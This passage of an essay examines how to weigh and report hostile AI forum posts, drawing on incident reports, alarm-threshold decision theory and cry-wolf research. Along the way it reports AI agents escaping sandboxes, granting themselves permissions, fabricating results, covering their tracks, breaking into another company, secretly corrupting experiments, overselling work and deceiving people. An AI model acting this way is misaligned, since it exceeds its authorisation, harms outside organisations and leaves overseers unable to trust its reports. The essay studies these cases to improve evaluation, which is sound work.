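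Anthropic had the most direct interest in the posts, because many of the agents ran on Claude. A widely viewed message on X said the company's headquarters must be "in full freak out mode". Alexander guessed that someone on its alignment team had been up all night trying to work out whether the agents' fake plotting could become real. He thought a developer might well cut off OpenClaw's access to its models, or retrain Claude not to play such games.

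Anthropic does not seem to have published any assessment of the hostile posts. Clark's newsletter, which is not a company statement, doesn't discuss them. Anthropic may have investigated and found nothing, or it may not have investigated. As the models' provider, it was better placed than outsiders to do so.

### What evaluators count

In May 2026, METR published its Frontier Risk Report, which it describes as the first industry-wide assessment of misalignment risks from agents that AI companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to much unpublished information. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The agents escaped from sandboxes, gave themselves extra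 permissions, fabricated results and tried to cover their tracks.

All of these are acts, or false statements about acts. The Decoder's summary mentions no forum posts, but that doesn't mean METR considered such posts and rejected them as evidence, because its report was about agents inside companies, not Moltbook. Like the screenshots, the 44 incidents don't give a rate by themselves. We would also need to know how many tasks the agents carried out.

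In a July post, METR listed the questions it wants investigators to answer after a serious incident. A forum post alone leaves many of them unanswered. The table applies the questions to the "evil" account's manifesto.

| What METR wants to know | What the public knows about the manifesto |
|---|---|
| Which model was involved? | Nothing; owners could choose from several |
| What were the conditions and safeguards? | The account's name, but not its character file or its owner's instructions |
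| How did the agent's reasoning develop? | Nothing; only the post itself is public |
| Did it deceive people or collude with other agents? | It posted openly, and most of the replies were dismissive or made little sense |
| Would it do something worse in other circumstances? | Nothing; a test would need the model and its full input |
| Did training cause the behaviour? | Nothing; an investigator would first have to identify the model |

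In METR's approach, an agent's act prompts an investigation, and investigators then need the agent's reasoning to judge its motives. Without that reasoning, they could hardly say that the act was deliberate. METR also wants outside investigators to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they would retrain models without parts of the data to see whether the behaviour changes. METR acknowledges that all this could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower first investigation could establish the basic facts sooner.

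The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was of the narrower kind. Its terms, which beSpacific (2026) reproduced, excluded the earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and how OpenAI had investigated the affair. The investigators couldn't run the main model, so METR's question of whether agents would behave worse in other circumstances remains open even for agents known to have done harm.

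Other researchers also look mainly at what models do. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic described tests in which models worked on AI research they objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro put zeros in place of some of the numbers an experiment needed, let the run appear successful, and admitted the change only when the researchers asked it directly. Several other models also interfered without permission but said that they had.

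Anthropic's researchers define covert sabotage as secretly changing the work instead of refusing or raising the matter with someone. By that definition, a model that openly refuses has behaved better than one that silently spoils the experiment. Some autonomy talk is open disagreement, so an evaluator who counted every objection as a sign of misalignment would give the model that refused a worse score than the one that silently sabotaged the work. A developer who trained models on such scores might teach them to hide their objections.

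Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* bases its judgement on ordinary work, in which AI systems are sloppy and oversell their results. An agent that oversells its work may sound cheerful and eager to please, so a search for hostility could miss it. The author often gives AI systems hard tasks whose results are difficult to check, and says this probably makes the problems more common and more visible. Selection can therefore bias evidence from conduct as well as evidence from talk.

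In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) search public sources for cases of scheming outside the laboratory, because models may do things in tests that they would not do in real use. An open manifesto would hardly count as scheming without some hidden act. Like Moltbook's readers, researchers who rely on public reports see only what people choose to publish, and some of it may be staged.

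Evaluators do pay attention to what models say to one another. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 reported conversations in which two copies drifted into talk of cosmic unity. The company knew which model was speaking, what its instructions were and how often the drift occurred, whereas a screenshot from Moltbook usually came with none of that information.

### What led OpenAI to stop

The Decoder reports that at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's realisation that its own agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. The agents had written tens of thousands of messages, but the break-in, rather than the messages, seems to have exposed them. The LessWrong commentary *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* argues that the public knows about OpenAI's internal failures only because the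 agents attacked another company. It also suggests that training models while a message board was active created a feedback loop of misaligned behaviour, and that OpenAI's costly remedies may not address the right problems.

OpenAI paused some of its training in August and more in September, after further unauthorised actions by its agents. In September it also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

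The reported reasons for these decisions concern agents exceeding their instructions and don't include expressed hostility. Staff may also have seen hostile remarks in the agents' logs and given them some weight. But the unauthorised actions were reason enough to stop, and OpenAI would have had to deal with them even if every message had been friendly.

Microsoft acted on hostile words alone with Bing's chatbot, as did xAI with Grok. Both chatbots spoke to the public under their makers' names. On Moltbook, readers couldn't tell whose model had written the manifesto, so no developer faced the same pressure to explain it.

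## Deciding when to raise an alarm, and what false alarms cost

Someone who finds a hostile post usually has to decide what to do before anyone knows who wrote it or which model was involved. Decision theory has a simple rule for choosing between an alarm and silence:

raise the alarm if p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

Here p is the probability that the problem is real, C_false is the cost of a false alarm, and C_miss is the cost of missing a real problem. Raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, because an alarm does damage only if nothing is wrong. Staying silent has an expected cost of p × C_miss. The threshold is the value of p at which these two costs are equal. If a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. At that probability, there would be 50 false alarms for every correct one.

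*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies an equivalent rule to Aesop's shepherd boy. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, a false alarm costs $60. If a wolf eats three sheep worth $200 each, the village loses $600. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. Up to 90% of his warnings could then be false, but the villagers in the fable stopped coming after two or three false alarms.

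### Responses short of a public alarm

The evaluator in the earlier example gave a 5% chance that a model was misaligned before its agent had posted anything. With a 2% threshold, that evaluator should already have raised the alarm, and should do the same for every similar model. This is absurd because the rule allows only two choices, raising the alarm or not, when an evaluator can usually take a less drastic step first.

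Suppose that the agent then posts its rant, which raises the probability that it is misaligned to 5.6%. If a false alarm causes a loss of 1 unit and a miss causes a loss of 50, the expected loss is 2.8 for staying silent and 0.94 for raising a public alarm immediately. The evaluator could instead test the model by rerunning it, which adds a loss of 0.05 units, and raise the alarm only if the test is positive. If the test catches 90% of misaligned models and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, the expected loss falls to about 0.38. These numbers are invented, but testing first will often be the best choice when tests add little loss and are reasonably accurate.

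Delay can remove most of the advantage of testing first. If one misaligned model in five would do its damage before the test finished, the expected loss from testing first would be about 0.88, nearly as high as from an immediate alarm. The evaluator could reduce that risk by restricting the agent's tools during the test.

The table lists six responses, roughly from the least to the most burdensome. There is no standard scale of this kind, so the evidence in the last column is a matter of judgement.

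| Response | Cost if nothing is wrong | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the record | Almost none | Any hostile or autonomy-seeking message, even an apparent joke |
| Ask for logs | Staff time and some loss of privacy for the owner | A message that an agent may have written and that an advertisement or a known prank doesn't explain |
| Rerun the model | Computing and a few days' work | The model's identity and most of its original input |
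| Restrict tools | A less useful agent | Access that could do serious harm, plus any sign that the agent might misuse it or obey strangers |
| Notify the developer | The developer's time | Hostility that persists under a neutral prompt, or any serious unauthorised act |
| Warn the public | Needless fear, unfair damage to a developer and perhaps lost credibility | An act or a repeated test result that someone else has checked, and a danger that the public can do something about |

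An evaluator doesn't have to take the steps in order. An agent that is emptying a wallet should lose its access before anyone asks for logs. Restricting an agent's tools doesn't require proof that it is misaligned.

The "evil" manifesto justified the first two responses. Outsiders could not take the third because they didn't know which model wrote the manifesto or what input it had received. Moltbook's open database justified private and public warnings, because anyone could verify the flaw and owners could protect themselves by replacing their keys.

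### Whether people stop listening

The simple rule also treats every alarm as if it were the first. Roulston and Smith extended it to allow for people who lose patience. In their model, the share of people who act on a warning is

compliance = (warning threshold)^λ

where λ measures how strongly people react to false alarms. If λ is 0, everyone always complies. If λ is 0.2, about 40% of people comply when forecasters warn at a probability of 1%, and about 79% when they wait until 30%.

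Suppose protection costs 1% of the loss it prevents, so the simple rule gives a threshold of 1%. If λ is about 0.2 and high-probability forecasts are common, the best threshold rises to about 30%, and using it more than halves the expected cost. But if confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold cuts the expected cost by less than 5%. Warnings about misaligned models are probably closer to the second case, since strong evidence is rare. An evaluator who stays silent to protect the credibility of later warnings may therefore gain little. Roulston and Smith acknowledge that the true relationship between thresholds and compliance is poorly understood.

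The evidence that false alarms make people ignore later warnings is mixed. *Socio-meteorology* (2021), which includes this cry-wolf effect in a model of flood warnings, calls its existence "still debatable". Tornado warnings are a good test of the effect because about three quarters of those in the United States are false.

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues found that people took less protective action in counties with more false alarms. If they measured the false-alarm ratio in percentage points, as their standard errors suggest, a ratio 10 points higher went with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action and about 39% lower odds of taking shelter. They urge significant caution about this result. Most people thought their area had few or no false alarms, and the actual ratio did not predict what they thought. People seem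 unlikely to lose patience with false alarms they haven't noticed, so some other difference between the counties may explain part of the result.

*Cry Wolf Effect?*, by Lim, Liu and Egnoto, reports four surveys about tornado warnings with 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take protective action. Lim and colleagues conclude that fears of a complacent public "may be overblown", although they also cite research by Simmons and Sutter in which tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms.

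Experiments are better at isolating the cause. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, asked people to decide whether to salt a town's roads after receiving a forecast and advice. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that the experiment had 354 participants and found a significant cry-wolf effect of moderate size. Yet Lim and colleagues list it among experiments that suggest no effect, because lowering the false-alarm ratio did not significantly improve compliance. Both descriptions could be right if only large differences in the ratio matter.

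*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2024) reports an experiment that gave people in the UK points to spend on protection over ten imaginary seasons. For the first nine seasons, some participants received forecasts that produced false alarms about 48% of the time, compared with 13% for accurate forecasts. These participants later spent less on protection when they received a warning, but the effect was small compared with that of the probability stated in the forecast. Participants who had experienced missed alarms spent more on protection, whether or not they received a warning.

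False alarms may have a greater effect on people who respond to alarms all day. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* says that designers usually set alarm thresholds very low to avoid misses, and that operators who get frequent false alarms may respond more slowly or less often. Staff who review a monitor's flags on agents' messages are in a similar position, because most flags can be wrong when hostile posts are rare.

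It is unclear how well any of this applies to public warnings about AI. People usually know within an hour or so whether a tornado has come, but they may never learn whether a warning that a model is misaligned was correct, and some will call it false because nothing has happened yet. No published study appears to have measured whether Moltbook reduced trust in AI safety researchers, so claims that it did are guesses.

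*Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, which found that people hesitate to warn of unlikely disasters because they expect blame if nothing happens. In one of the studies, 500 AI researchers worried more about criticism for warning of an unlikely but severe AI risk than of a likely but moderate one, with average ratings of 3.56 and 2.96. The researchers were only imagining a warning, and the study measured their fear of criticism, not any actual loss of public trust. Still, if experts keep quiet for this reason, the public will hear too few careful warnings and a larger share of careless ones.

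### The dispute over credibility

Some people think hostile AI posts that go viral discredit serious warnings. A reader who learns that a frightening screenshot came from an advertiser's bot may be less willing to believe a careful report about agents that broke into a company.

*Lessons from a Chimp*, by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025), makes a related argument by comparing research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". Researchers collected impressive moments like this without checking how often they would occur by chance. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every interaction between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Funders withdrew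 from the field after he published his results.

Summerfield and colleagues criticise research on scheming for relying on anecdotes, lacking hypotheses and controls, having weak theories, and exaggerating its findings. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 deceived a worker on the TaskRabbit website into solving a test meant to keep bots out. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web on the model's behalf.

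They also think menacing stories can make ordinary confusion look sinister. Suppose researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert but also tell it that another is better. Nobody will be afraid if it wavers between the two, but if it wavers between finishing a task and shutting itself down, researchers may report that it resists shutdown. A control experiment with a harmless story would show whether conflicting instructions were enough to cause the behaviour.

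By these standards, a Moltbook screenshot is worse evidence than most of the studies the paper criticises, which tend to have published code and transcripts. But the paper dates from July 2025, a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an agent in a test at the institute behind the paper invented people to promote malicious code. Neither incident was a controlled experiment, but both affected real organisations, and nobody had scripted the break-in or the deception.

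Summerfield and colleagues discuss the objection that scheming could be so catastrophic that we should accept any kind of data as evidence for it. They reply that people should assess evidence without regard to the stakes, because doing otherwise invites groupthink and confirmation bias. This is correct for estimating the probability of misalignment, but the stakes should affect how high that probability must be to justify an investigation. An evaluator can believe that a hostile post raises the probability by less than one percentage point and still think that a 2% risk deserves an investigation, without exaggerating the evidence.

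Others worry more that people will dismiss hostile talk out of habit. Someone who explains every hostile post as role-play will probably do the same when a misaligned model writes one. Developers who had learned to ignore hostile words would have taken longer to repair Tay, Sydney and Grok.

*The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* argues that we shouldn't dismiss people because an unlikely disaster they warned about didn't happen. We should ask what probability they gave, and whether it was high enough to justify precautions. If someone correctly gives a 5% chance to each of ten independent disasters, there is a 60% chance that none of them will happen. With nearly 60 such warnings, that chance falls to 5%. The argument is sound, but it applies only to people who stated a probability when they gave the warning, not to someone who announced that the agents were about to revolt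 and later claimed to have meant a 5% chance.

Failing to warn can also damage credibility. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* contrasts a false alarm with two failures to warn. People later judged the 1976–77 evacuation around La Soufrière in the Caribbean justified even though no eruption followed, but the lack of warning at Ontake in 2014 and Whakaari in 2019 drew lasting criticism. These are selected cases, but they fit the experiment in which missed alarms led people to spend more on protection even when no warning came.

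The two worries call for different responses. The risk of losing credibility is a good reason not to publish a screenshot as a warning. But saving a post and asking for the logs makes no public claim, so it would hardly damage credibility if the post turned out to be a joke.

### Reporting hostile talk accurately

Anyone reporting a message should begin with any doubts about who wrote it, because many readers won't get past the first lines. They should name the model if it has been established and otherwise say that it is unknown. "Claude called for human extinction" is a much stronger claim than "an account on a forum where many agents run on Claude called for human extinction". People who call a post fake should be just as careful not to claim more than has been established.

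The report should also give the base rate and explain how the post was found. Summerfield and colleagues recommend that researchers who cite an example say how often the behaviour occurred and clearly describe the circumstances. They also advise caution with words that imply beliefs or desires. A post can support the statement "the agent wrote that it wanted freedom", but not "the agent wanted freedom".

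If the report includes a warning, it should give a probability, even a rough one. In an experiment with forecasts, *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* found that people were more likely to act on a warning when it gave a probability than when it gave a flat recommendation. Forecasts that combined the two kept most of the benefit. Caviola and colleagues found that when a predicted disaster didn't happen, people blamed the warner less if the warner had stated how likely it was.

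Finally, the report should separate what agents wrote from what they did. An accurate account of the "evil" manifesto could be quite short:

An account named "evil" called for human extinction on Moltbook. Nobody has established whether a person or an agent wrote the post, or which model was involved, and nobody has reported an attack that followed from it. In a keyword count, about 0.5% of posts from the forum's first nine days were anti-human.

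A report on the agents that attacked Hugging Face should begin with the break-in and use their messages to explain how and why they did it.
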